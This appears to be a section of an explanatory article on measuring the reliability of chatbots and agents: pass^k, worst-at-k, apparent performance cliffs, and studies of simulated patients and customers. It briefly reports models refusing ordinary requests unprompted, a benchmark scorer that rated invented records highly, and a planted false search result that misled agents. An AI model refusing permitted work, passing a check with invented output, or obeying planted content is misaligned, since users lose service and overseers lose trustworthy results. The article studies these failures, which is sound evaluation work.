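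All of these measures also depend on the scorer giving failures low scores. The benchmark's original scorer checked the format of a submission and the agent's own description of it, but not the records. It gave 0.987 to both the correct list and a list of invented records, and 0.648 to an empty list that was properly formatted and described. With that scorer, an agent could fail completely and still have a fairly high minimum score.

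### Repeated runs: pass^k and pass@k

For repeated runs, the best-known measure comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and change orders or flight bookings. Researchers who test code-writing models had long used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programmers, who can run each attempt and keep the one that works. A customer-service agent gets one attempt per customer, but many customers bring the same problem. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all of k independent runs of a scenario succeed, averaged over scenarios. If θ is the chance of success on a scenario,

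pass^k = average over scenarios of θ^k

pass@k = average over scenarios of 1 − (1 − θ)^k

Chatbot D always passes the same 300 of 400 scenarios, while chatbot E has a 0.75 probability of passing each scenario. They have the same pass rate but very different results on both measures.

| | Chatbot D | Chatbot E |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| pass^4 | 0.75 | 0.316 |
| pass@4 | 0.75 | 0.996 |
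| Scenarios that it never passes | 100 | 0 |

E's pass^4 is 0.75⁴, and its pass@4 is 1 − 0.25⁴.

With k = 2 the measure is a familiar quantity in another form:

pass^2 = (pass rate)² + variance of the scenario means

For D this is 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75, and for E it is 0.5625 + 0 = 0.5625. For a given pass rate p, pass^k is lowest, at p^k, when every scenario has the same chance of success, and highest, at p, when each scenario either always passes or always fails.

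So among chatbots with the same pass rate, pass^k gives the highest score to the one whose failures are most concentrated. D scores far higher than the others, even though it never passes 100 of the scenarios. A company that reports pass^4 as evidence that there are no scenarios where its chatbot does terribly has misunderstood the measure. Any report of pass^4 should also give the number of scenarios that the chatbot never passed.

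Evaluators don't know θ and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs of a scenario succeeded, Yao and colleagues estimate that scenario's pass^k as

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the chance that k runs drawn at random from the n are all successes. With 15 successes in 20 runs and k = 4, it gives 1,365 ÷ 4,845, or 0.282. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k).

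The simpler method of raising the observed pass rate to the power k, which here gives 0.75⁴ = 0.316, produces an estimate that is too high on average. Luck puts some observed pass rates above the true value and others below it, and once they are raised to the fourth power, the overestimates outweigh the underestimates. The formula with combinations corrects for this.

GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, succeeded in 61.2% of single runs on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If its failures had been spread evenly over the tasks, pass^8 would have been about 2%, and if it had always failed the same tasks, pass^8 would have been 61%. GPT-4o was therefore between E and D. It solved some tasks nearly every time and was erratic on others.

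Much of this variation may have come from the simulated user. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated user's to 1, so the agent had little randomness but met a somewhat different conversation in each run. Their pass^8 is therefore closer to a test of how well the agent copes with different phrasings than of whether it repeats itself under identical conditions.

GPT-4o is long out of date, and there are few newer results on the same tasks. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on 15 of the retail tasks. It passed 11 the first time, and the same 11 plus two more the second time. Its pass^2 was 73% and its pass rate was 80%, which looks much steadier than GPT-4o, but 15 tasks are too few to conclude much. They also found that an agent that does nothing passes five of the 115 retail tasks.

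The same counting works across wordings instead of runs. Faghih and colleagues measured how often a model got all five wordings right, which is in effect pass^5, and how often it got at least one right, which is in effect pass@5.

### Two agents with nearly the same success rate

D and E are invented extremes, but two current models come close to them. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. The agent talks to a simulated user, looks things up and changes records. A run passes only if the database ends up exactly as it should, with nothing missing or extra. In 30 tasks, the agent's last message must also meet certain requirements. Every model attempted every task 20 times.

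| Model | Single-run success | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 91.1% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks only fifth on single-run success but second on pass^20. Kimi-K3 is within one point of Astra on single runs and has the highest pass@20 of all 18 models, but it falls to 17.6% on pass^20. The reason can be seen in the last two columns. Astra, which is close to D, had mixed results on only 129 tasks, while Kimi-K3, which is close to E, had mixed results on 408.

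Kimi-K3 would suit a business where an employee can check the result, undo a failed attempt and try again, because it will eventually complete nearly every task. If each request gets only one attempt, the two models complete about the same number, but Astra would be the better fit because the business can learn which requests not to give it.

Broken tasks alone don't explain why Astra failed 147 tasks every time. Kimi-K3, which has a slightly lower average, failed only 31 tasks every time, so it must have solved at least 116 of those 147 at least once.

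The pass^20 figures come from the simpler estimate, the observed pass rate raised to the power 20. Li and colleagues chose it because the formula with combinations gives 0 to every task with fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to tell weak models apart. When k equals the number of runs, the formula with combinations gives the share of tasks that passed every time. For Kimi-K3 that share is 68 ÷ 507, or 13.4%, compared with 17.6% under the simpler estimate. For Astra it is 45.6%. Claude Opus 5's published figure equals its share of perfect tasks, so it seems to come from the formula with combinations. Claude Opus 5 leads under either formula, because the simpler estimate can't be lower.

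An agent can also fail a test that requires 20 successes in a row because of faults that are not its own. Li and colleagues count a technical error, such as a failed connection to the model, as a failed run. They checked a sample of 9,157 conversations and found that 63 had ended in a technical error. If such errors occurred at random and at that rate across all runs, a flawless agent would have a pass^20 of about 87%.

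The simulated user can also spoil a run, for example by inventing an order number. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of the simulated user's replies, and the checks flagged 6.3% for a contradiction or an important unsupported claim. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they reviewed, so the true rate is probably lower. The flagged share also ranged from 0.4% of the user's replies to Qwen3.6-27B to 24% of those to GPT-5.2. If even part of that difference is real, some agents took a harder test than others.

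Thinkingbox is also easy because its simulated user is patient, sticks to the goal and does not misremember facts. The results don't show how pass^20 would change with a user who gets angry or gives contradictory answers.

Pass^k is also a pass/fail measure, so it doesn't show how bad a failure is. Forgetting a refund counts the same as cancelling the wrong booking. Li and colleagues looked at 79,853 failed runs from 12 models and found an unintended extra change in 43% of them and a missing change in 25%. About 81% of the failures ended in an orderly way after the agent had changed at least one record, so the customer would often have had no reason to suspect a problem from the conversation alone.

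### Repeated runs with graded scores

Conversations about health or distress rarely have a simple pass or fail. Worst-at-k does the job of pass^k for graded scores. It is the lowest score among k runs of a scenario, averaged over scenarios. OpenAI reported it for the HealthBench conversations in 2025. To estimate it from n runs, an evaluator sorts the scores of a scenario from the lowest, x₁, to the highest, xₙ, and calculates

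worst-at-k = sum over i of xᵢ × C(n − i, k − 1) ÷ C(n, k)

Each score is multiplied by the chance that it is the lowest of k runs drawn at random. If every score is 0 or 1, the result equals the estimate of pass^k.

Suppose a chatbot answers the same question ten times, scoring 80 nine times and 20 once. The mean, which is also worst-at-1, is 74. Two randomly chosen runs include the bad one 20% of the time, so worst-at-2 is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 80, or 68. Worst-at-5 is 50 and worst-at-10 is 20. Worst-at-k can never rise as k grows, so a drop by itself isn't informative. The size of the drop matters, as does whether another chatbot drops less at the same k.

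Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) calculated worst-at-k for six models in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*. They chose 60 of their 2,069 written clinical cases, two for each of 30 criteria such as recognising a critical illness or avoiding a dangerous combination of drugs. They then collected ten answers per case from each model. Each case was a single question rather than a conversation.

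Every model's score fell considerably as k rose. MedGPT, a specialised medical model, lost about a third of its score by k = 10. DeepSeek-R1 scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for k between 1 and 3 and about 0.4 at k = 10, while OpenAI's o3 was already at about 0.4 by k = 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost about two thirds of their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended below 0.1, but it had also scored below 0.4 on all 30 criteria in the full test, so its low worst-at-10 score was mostly predictable from its average. The other models also rank in roughly the same order on worst-at-k as on average score. The measure mainly adds the size of the drop, which is large enough to worry anyone planning to rely on a single answer.

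There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. The models date from the first half of 2025. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, the model that ranked first. DeepSeek-R1 was both the judge and one of the models tested. Wang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of cancer specialists on 411 criteria. Their agreement was 0.601, where 1 is perfect, but the specialists' agreement with one another averaged only 0.625.

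An unreliable judge distorts worst-at-k more than it distorts a mean. In a mean, verdicts that are too harsh and too generous partly cancel out, but the lowest of ten scores tends to be the one where the judge was harshest. If a judge wrongly failed 3% of perfect answers at random, a perfect model would have a worst-at-10 of 0.74 on pass/fail items. Judge error could explain part of the drop in the clinical results, but measuring how much would require scoring the same answers several times.

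Percentiles are less sensitive to a single odd score. Laban and colleagues (2025) used them in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* to separate how well a model can perform from how consistently it does so. They ran a model repeatedly on each task and took the 90th percentile of its scores as its aptitude, roughly what it achieves on a good run. They called the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles its unreliability.

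"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" gave each model the same task both as one complete message and as a conversation in which a simulated user revealed the requirements piece by piece. Average scores were 39% lower in the conversations. Aptitude fell only moderately while unreliability more than doubled, meaning the models could still do the tasks, but far less dependably. This is some of the best evidence that the length and form of a conversation affect the worst runs more than the best ones. However, the tasks were things like coding and maths, and the models have since been replaced.

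The percentile gap can mislead when scores are pass/fail. With enough runs, a model that passes a scenario 85% of the time and one that passes it 15% of the time both have a 90th percentile of 1 and a 10th percentile of 0, so both have the maximum unreliability of 1. A model that always fails has an unreliability of 0, the same as one that always passes. In every scenario, unreliability is 0 for chatbot D and 1 for chatbot E. D's weakness shows up only in its aptitude, which is 0 on the 100 scenarios it always fails.

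### Has reliability kept pace with accuracy?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years as agents on two benchmarks. They conclude that reliability has improved only slightly while accuracy has risen much faster, and that the leading companies' models are similar in this respect. These findings suggest that evaluators still need repeated runs even as models improve.

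They define reliability more broadly than success on repeated runs. Their overall score is the average of three parts. Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money. Robustness compares accuracy before and after a disturbance, such as a tool that stops responding or a reworded instruction. Predictability is high when an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still average well.

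Their measure of consistent outcomes, for a scenario that an agent passes with a frequency of p, is (2p − 1)², averaged over scenarios. It is closely related to the between-run part of the variance:

outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × average variance within scenarios

D scores 1 and E scores 0.25. As with the SD, an agent that fails everything looks perfectly steady. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, because they want to measure reliability separately from ability. But when models start to solve hard tasks some of the time, their consistency on those tasks falls, so real progress can look like a decline in the trend.

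Consistent outcomes also make up only one ninth of the overall score, because they are one of three components of consistency, which is itself one of three parts of the total. An agent that always succeeds but takes a different route each time loses points for that variation, which might not matter to a customer but might matter a great deal to an auditor who has to reconstruct what the agent did.

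Thinkingbox includes newer models and supports a more optimistic reading, at least for tasks of that kind. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, single-run success rose from about a third to two thirds. The number of tasks that passed all 20 runs rose from 70 to 241, and the number that never passed fell from 222 to 106. Some of this is arithmetic, since pass^20 rises steeply as single-run success approaches 100%. If an agent's success rate on a task improves from 90% to 99%, its chance of 20 successes in a row rises from 12% to 82%. But a business that needs the same task done correctly every time still benefits.

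OpenAI's models changed differently. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, the number of tasks the model always passed rose from 44 to 231, but the number it never passed also rose, from 77 to 147. Rabanser and colleagues' formula would count both changes as gains in consistency, even though asking again doesn't help a customer whose request is among those 147.

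## When is a sharp drop a real cliff?

GPT-6 Astra failed 147 Thinkingbox tasks in all 20 runs, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation, but these failures may still not be cliffs. Anyone claiming a cliff needs a predicted score based on the chatbot's other results, and evidence that neither chance nor the scoring rule produced the gap between the predicted and actual scores.

### Four kinds of sudden drop

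The simplest kind of cliff is a single scenario on which a chatbot scores far below its other results. Echo-N1's developers used the word this way. The predicted score has to allow for the scenario's difficulty. Suppose a chatbot averages 75, while other chatbots average 70 overall and 40 on this scenario. The others score 30 points lower on it, so a reasonable prediction for this chatbot is 45. A score of 42 would be unremarkable, but a score of 10 would need explaining. The number of scenarios matters too, because one of them always has the lowest score. If scores followed a bell curve, the lowest of 100 would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean even without a cliff.

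A chatbot's scores can also fall slowly as scenarios get harder, then drop sharply past some level of difficulty. To show this, an evaluator needs several scenarios at each level, rated for difficulty before the test. A single scenario at the hardest level can't show it, because that scenario may be unusual for other reasons.

Other drops appear as a conversation lengthens. Every turn is another chance to make a serious mistake, so some decline is inevitable. If a chatbot gets through each turn safely with probability p, it gets through T turns with probability

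p^T

If a chatbot has a 95% chance of getting each turn right, its chance of getting every turn right is 77% over 5 turns, 36% over 20 and 13% over 40, even though it is as good on turn 40 as on turn 1. In a real cliff, the risk per turn jumps at some point. To test for one, the evaluator also has to use the same problems at every length, since harder problems may lead to longer conversations. Laban and colleagues did something similar when they gave models the same task in one message or in pieces, but they compared two forms of conversation, not a range of lengths.

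A small change to a scenario can cause a large drop in score. For example, rows of quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's score by more than 16 points. The evaluator should run both versions repeatedly and ask someone who hasn't seen the results whether the change leaves the problem and the right response the same. An evaluator who tries 50 changes and reports the worst one should rerun it, because the worst of 50 results is partly luck.

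### How scoring creates cliffs

Suppose evaluators arrange seven scenarios from easiest to hardest, and a chatbot's expected quality falls by 5 points at each step, from 80 to 50. They publish only whether each run reached a pass mark of 65. The last two columns assume that scores from repeated runs of a scenario follow a bell curve around the chatbot's expected quality on that scenario.

| Difficulty | Expected quality | Result if runs never vary | Pass rate, between-run SD of 5 | Pass rate, between-run SD of 15 |
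|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | Pass | 99.9% | 84% |
| 2 | 75 | Pass | 98% | 75% |
| 3 | 70 | Pass | 84% | 63% |
| 4 | 65 | Pass | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 60 | Fail | 16% | 37% |
| 6 | 55 | Fail | 2% | 25% |
| 7 | 50 | Fail | 0.1% | 16% |

If runs never vary, the pass rate drops from 100% to 0% between levels 4 and 5, where quality falls by the same 5 points as everywhere else. With an SD of 15, the pass rate falls gradually. A steadier chatbot therefore seems to have a sharper cliff, even though quality declines at the same rate for all three.

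A pass mark can also hide a real cliff, such as a collapse from 60 to 5, because both scores are failures.

Evaluators can easily check whether a drop is real by moving the pass mark. If they change it to 55, the drop in the third column moves to between levels 6 and 7. A real break in quality would stay at the same level, as long as the pass mark lies between the scores just before and after the break. Graded scores, if the evaluators have them, show directly whether quality drops sharply.

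Rules that require everything to be right, such as counting only DistressBench conversations in which a chatbot met every criterion, have a similar effect. If a chatbot's chance of meeting each of ten criteria falls from 98% to 80%, its chance of meeting all ten falls from 82% to 11%.

This problem became well known through a debate over "emergent abilities", skills that small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to gain all at once. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of score could explain these jumps. They had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when an answer counted only if it was entirely correct, but the improvement was gradual when they scored the same answers by how much of each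 was wrong. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scores, both of which give each answer either 1 or 0.

Small tests added to the illusion. Some small models seemed unable to do the arithmetic at all, but when Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions, every model scored above chance. Similarly, a chatbot that fails all 25 runs at some level of difficulty could still have a true success rate as high as about 13%.

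Some jumps still appear when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice tests during training and found the same turning point with right-or-wrong scoring and with two continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output shifted together, which is hard to explain as an effect of a pass mark. The question is still open, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

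A jump that comes from the scoring rule can also matter in practice. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that researchers should consider what a score means for the task as well as its mathematical form. If the pass mark of 65 is just a round number, the drop in the table means little. But if a run passes only when the chatbot tells a suicidal user how to reach help, a drop in the pass rate means fewer people get that information, even if the rest of the conversation declined gradually.

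A 2025 dispute about puzzles involved several of these problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed to near zero once puzzles passed a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and one illegal move spoils the solution. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objected that long solutions risked exceeding the models' output limits, that models sometimes chose to stop early, and that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later study of two of the puzzles, also criticised the use of unsolvable ones. Shojaee and colleagues then dropped those and the tallest towers, and the collapse remained. With eight disks, which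 take 255 moves, the first error came at around move 40, far from any output limit. Neither removing the randomness from one model's word choice nor giving models the solution method prevented the collapse. A constant error rate doesn't explain it either. At one error in 40 moves, a model would solve a five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, only about 46% of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved it. But when Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the programs were nearly always correct, although there were few trials. The collapse was real when these models had to write out every move, but it didn't show that they couldn't work out the method.

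### Checking a suspected cliff

Suppose chatbot F scores 38 in a conversation with a user who has chest pain and keeps changing their story. Before the test, two clinicians who had not seen any results rated the scenario 3 out of 6 for difficulty. F averages 77 on the other scenarios with that rating, 39 points higher than its score here.

The difficulty ratings have to come first and can't depend on F's scores. If the evaluators call a scenario hard because F failed it, F will always seem to collapse on hard scenarios. Scores from other chatbots can replace clinicians' ratings.

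The evaluators then repeat the scenario and leave the first run out of the new average, because they picked the scenario for that run's low score. If nine of ten new runs score about 77 and one scores 35, F has an occasional lapse that could happen in any conversation. If the ten new runs average 44 with little variation, something about the scenario consistently causes F to fail.

The evaluators test close variants of the scenario to find which part causes the drop. They change the user's name, age and phrasing, and F still scores about 44. They then remove the four contradictions from the user's story, and F scores 80. Contradictions look like the cause, so the evaluators write ten new scenarios for each number of contradictions from zero to five.

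| Contradictions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F's average score | 82 | 79 | 77 | 74 | 45 | 42 |

A plot of these averages needs intervals. If scores within each group have an SD of 15, the 95% interval around each average is about 11 points either way. That gives 63 to 85 for three contradictions and 34 to 56 for four, so the two do not overlap. With three scenarios per group, each interval would extend 37 points either way and the two would overlap.

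The evaluators can then fit a straight line and a line with a break. With d for the number of contradictions,

straight line: score = a − b × d

line with a break: score = a − b × d − c × (1 if d is above the break, 0 otherwise)

where c is the size of the extra drop. The best straight line falls by 8.7 points per contradiction and predicts 62 for three contradictions, 12 points too low. The best broken line falls by 2.6 points per contradiction, with an extra drop of about 27 points between three and four, and it misses no average by more than half a point.

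The broken line can fit the scores better than a straight line even when there is no real cliff, because it has an extra number to adjust and the evaluators chose where to put the break after seeing the results. They can correct for this by writing new scenarios with three and four contradictions and checking whether the drop appears again. They can also simulate many sets of scores from a straight line with the same amount of random variation, find the best-fitting break in each, and count how often the drop is at least 27 points.

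A steep S-shaped curve would also fit the six averages, and no test can fully rule one out. If nearly all of the drop happens between the third contradiction and the fourth, the difference between a steep curve and a cliff hardly matters to users.

The last check is to run other chatbots on the same scenarios. If only F collapses at four contradictions, the weakness is specific to F. If they all do, the user may no longer be giving enough information for anyone to respond well, or the scoring guide may be unreasonable. A human expert can usually determine which by attempting the same scenarios. A failure that every chatbot shares still harms users, but switching to another chatbot won't help them.

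### Is the failure systematic?

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, used repetition and close variants on a large scale. Their automated search looks for ordinary requests that trigger an unsuitable habit in a model, such as answering with code or refusing when nothing calls for it. Because the search keeps the requests with the worst results, some may be there by luck. For each experiment, they therefore took the 45 highest-scoring requests, wrote 20 variants of each with the same substance, and collected 100 responses to every variant, for a total of 90,000 per experiment.

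In most of the nine experiments, the variants still failed tens of percent of the time, only slightly less often than the original requests, so the search had found recurring failures and not just unlucky responses. The main exception was an experiment on unnecessary mathematics, where failures were rare from the start.

One failure that Murray and colleagues studied more closely shows why an average over variants isn't enough. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 could reply "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." They then asked it about 2+5=7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. Haiku wrongly said no every time to "Is this true: 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Even with only 20 repeats, that difference is too large to be luck. With "Is two+5=7?" it was wrong 65% of the time. They found no clear pattern in which wordings led to errors.

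This is a clear example of a large drop after a small change in wording. An evaluator who tried only the second wording would have found nothing wrong, and one who tried only the first would have concluded that Haiku always rejects the sum.

The researchers could also test the cause in Tülu 3, an open model. It wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, and its training data included about 250 examples that correctly deny false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. When the researchers trained models with fewer of those denials, or with more examples of true inventions, the models rejected true facts less often. Outside evaluators can't normally run this test on commercial models, because their training data is secret.

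All of these tests used a single message and a single reply. Most also ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. Failures in the Claude models became much rarer and harder to reproduce when Anthropic's published system prompts were added. A cliff in a model without a system prompt may therefore be much smaller in the finished product, and an evaluator who wants to warn users should test the version those users have.

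### Patients who invent symptoms

*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence from conversations. A language model plays a patient, and the model under test asks questions for up to 20 turns before giving a diagnosis. The patient's behaviour varies in five ways (consistency, understanding of the illness, clarity, openness and attitude), each with one cooperative level and two difficult ones. The 17 settings consist of one with a fully cooperative patient, ten with a single difficult behaviour, and six that combine two. Five models each attempted 85 cases in every setting, for a total of 7,225 conversations.

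The table shows the percentage of cases that each model diagnosed correctly.

| Model | Cooperative patient | Occasional contradictions | Fabrication | Worst setting | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 | 85.9 | 60.0 | 36.5 (fabrication and denial) | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 63.5 | 40.0 (fabrication and denial) | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 55.3 | 29.4 (fabrication and withholding) | 48.2 |
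| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1 | 65.9 | 54.1 | 28.2 (fabrication and incoherence) | 45.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4 | 70.6 | 49.4 | 30.6 (fabrication and incoherence) | 38.8 |

These drops are too large to be luck, even though the last column shows each model's worst result out of 16. Gemini dropped the most partly because it started highest. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 each lost 62% of their starting accuracy, slightly more than Gemini's 60%.

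Luo and colleagues describe a threshold in how models respond to inconsistent patients. Occasional contradictions lowered the models' scores by an average of 3.1 points, and invented symptoms lowered them by 22.4. When patients misunderstood their illness, scores fell more smoothly, by 5.9 points for partial understanding and 10.3 for complete denial. But three levels of inconsistency are too few to distinguish a sudden drop from a steep decline, and there is no reason to think the levels are evenly spaced. Diagnoses were also either right or wrong, so a model that gradually became less sure of the right answer could suddenly switch to a wrong one.

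The results for combined behaviours are stronger evidence of something that the separate results would not predict. If two behaviours do their damage independently, the expected accuracy with both is

accuracy with the first × accuracy with the second ÷ accuracy with a cooperative patient

DeepSeek V3.2 scored 74.1% with a cooperative patient, 54.1% with fabrication and 72.9% with incoherence. Its expected accuracy with both behaviors was therefore 53.2%, but it scored 28.2%. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 19% to 30% below expectation in the three pairs that involved fabrication, and close to expectation in the three that didn't. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly above expectation (52.9% against 50.7%) when patients both fabricated and withheld information.

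Luo and colleagues also looked at the cases that a model had solved with a cooperative patient and with each of the two behaviours alone. In the pairs that involved fabrication, models failed 35% to 44% of these cases when both behaviours were present. Some of those failures are probably chance, because each model had only one conversation per case and setting. The pairs without fabrication, where models failed 11% to 16% of such cases, give a rough idea of how often chance failures happen.

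In one case, the patient has a harmless form of vertigo that head movements set off. All five models diagnosed it when the patient cooperated, only fabricated or only withheld information. When the patient did both, four of the five diagnosed a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The patient exaggerated how long the episode had lasted and no longer volunteered the details that would have corrected this. Qwen 3.5 Plus got the diagnosis right after asking whether the dizziness began when the patient rolled over in bed. Four models are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, but repeating the conversation a few times would have been a better test.

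All five models did worse when patients fabricated, so the weakness isn't specific to one of them, and it may not be specific to language models. Fabrication gives the doctor false evidence, and Luo and colleagues did not test human doctors on the same simulated patients. The models also had no laboratory results or records to check the story against. All the results depend on how one model, Claude Opus 4.5, played the patient. In a sample of 70 conversations with difficult patients, it showed the required behaviour 94% of the time.

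### One false search result

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) did include people. Shah and Ozgur tested agents that search for information and answer questions, which is quite different from talking to a distressed user, but they isolated a single change more cleanly than most studies of conversation do. They had a language model generate four small invented internets, totaling 15,476 articles, so that the agents couldn't answer from memory. Each agent answered 587 questions ten times under normal conditions and ten times with an article written to contradict the correct answer added at the top of its first search's results.

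In one example, several reliable sites give the maximum fine under an invented law as $2.5 million. The added article cites a nonexistent study, claims the maximum is $8.7 million and describes the correct figure as a common mistake. The accurate articles stayed in the index, and the agent could search and read for up to 100 rounds.

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. Among other OpenAI models, o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7% and GPT-4o from 27.2% to 3.8%. Two smaller models answered almost nothing correctly in either condition, so their accuracy could barely fall. GPT-5's 95% intervals were about one point either way, and they stayed within about three points when Shah and Ozgur grouped the results by world and run.

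The agents hardly reacted to the conflicting evidence, although all had been instructed to be sceptical and to compare sources. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page reads per question normally and 6.61 with the false article. The agents also remained confident in their wrong answers.

People who used the same search tool scored 98% normally and 93% with the false article. These figures are imprecise because people answered only 50 questions, all from one of the four worlds, but they show that the questions were still answerable. The agents' drop is therefore much harder to excuse than the drops in MedDialBench.

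The change involved one article among thousands, but that article was tailored to the question and appeared in the most prominent position, so it is debatable whether the change was small. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Each agent answered every question ten times, but the published averages don't show whether GPT-5 was misled on the same questions each time.

Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position, so their result shows a large drop after a single change but does not locate a threshold. To look for one, they would have to place the same article second, fifth and tenth and plot accuracy against position.

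## How are hard and adversarial scenarios built?

Shah and Ozgur made their search test hard by adding a single false article, so they knew what had caused the agents to fail. Hard conversations usually combine several difficulties. An angry user, for example, may also be vague, want something unusual and keep changing the subject. How evaluators build these conversations affects how well they can tell what caused a failure and whether real users would run into it.

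### Choosing scenarios by rated difficulty

Evaluators can start from a large pool of scenarios, rate each one for difficulty and draw some from every level. Even a sample of 30 scenarios can then cover a wide range. Clinicians or other experts can rate the scenarios, but evaluators often rely on labels that come with the data.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, took 298 conversations from a public collection about ethically awkward behaviour. They sampled by label to cover six categories, from harmless to seriously illegal. In one conversation, the user argues that a shop's loss of one vase doesn't matter because stores are rich. A language model turned each conversation into a profile of its user, including the user's attitude towards the assistant and habits such as shifting blame. A simulated user with that profile then talked to each chatbot.

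The labels describe how serious the subject is, which turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty. Llama 3 8B averaged 5.8 out of 10 on serious crimes and 7.4 on harmless subjects, but GPT-4o scored between 7.7 and 7.9 in all six categories. Difficulty ratings are predictions, so evaluators should check them against results from chatbots other than the ones they want to test.

### Raising the pressure in steps

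Evaluators can take ordinary scenarios and make them harder step by step, instead of collecting hard ones. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this with customer-service agents in *SAGE*. They turned the written procedures for six kinds of service, such as airline refunds and parcel deliveries, into flowcharts and had 27 language models follow them while talking to a simulated customer.

The customer has three levels of adversarial intensity. At the zero level, the customer is friendly and wants something the agent can provide. At the weak level, the request is ambiguous or runs into an obstacle, such as an unpaid bill. At the strong level, the customer is angry or has an emergency and demands an immediate solution.

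Each model gets a score for logical compliance, which measures how well it follows the flowchart, and a score for chat quality, which three model judges assign. From the zero to the strong level, average logical compliance fell from 69.2 to 59.8 out of 100, while chat quality fell only from 63.1 to 61.2. Shi and colleagues call this pattern "Empathy Resilience". The models stay polite while they get the procedure wrong, so a customer might not notice the error at first.

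The averages over the six services are tidier than the results for each one.

| Service | Logical compliance: zero, weak, strong | Chat quality: zero, weak, strong |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivery | 84.0, 59.5, 54.5 | 55.2, 61.6, 63.6 |
| Airline refunds | 46.3, 63.2, 60.3 | 63.3, 63.0, 63.4 |
| Property service | 64.4, 60.3, 68.8 | 67.9, 65.9, 60.0 |
| All six services | 69.2, 67.0, 59.8 | 63.1, 63.0, 61.2 |

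In airline refunds and property service, the models followed the procedure better with the most difficult customers than with the easiest. Chat quality looks stable partly because a rise of 8.4 points in parcel delivery offset a fall of 7.9 in property service. In property service, the models became less pleasant and more correct, the reverse of the main finding.

The results are uneven partly because the levels change what the customer wants, and sometimes the right response, as well as the customer's mood. In the telecom scenario, a customer under contract asks for a different package and would owe a penalty fee. The agent should change the package if the customer is calm, but pass the conversation to a human if the customer is discontented. Making this customer angrier changes the task, so a lower score doesn't show that anger made the model worse at the original one.

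The share of unreadable outputs also rose with intensity, from 1.2% to 3.7%. But one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced about 70% of all unreadable outputs across the 27 models, and 44% of its own outputs were unreadable, so it may account for much of the rise.

Shi and colleagues found that models' scores spread out as customers became more adversarial, and concluded that hostile customers separate strong models from weak ones more clearly. That may be right, but their box plots show only differences between models. Checking whether any one model became more erratic would require its scores on individual conversations.

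### The same problem with and without the difficulty

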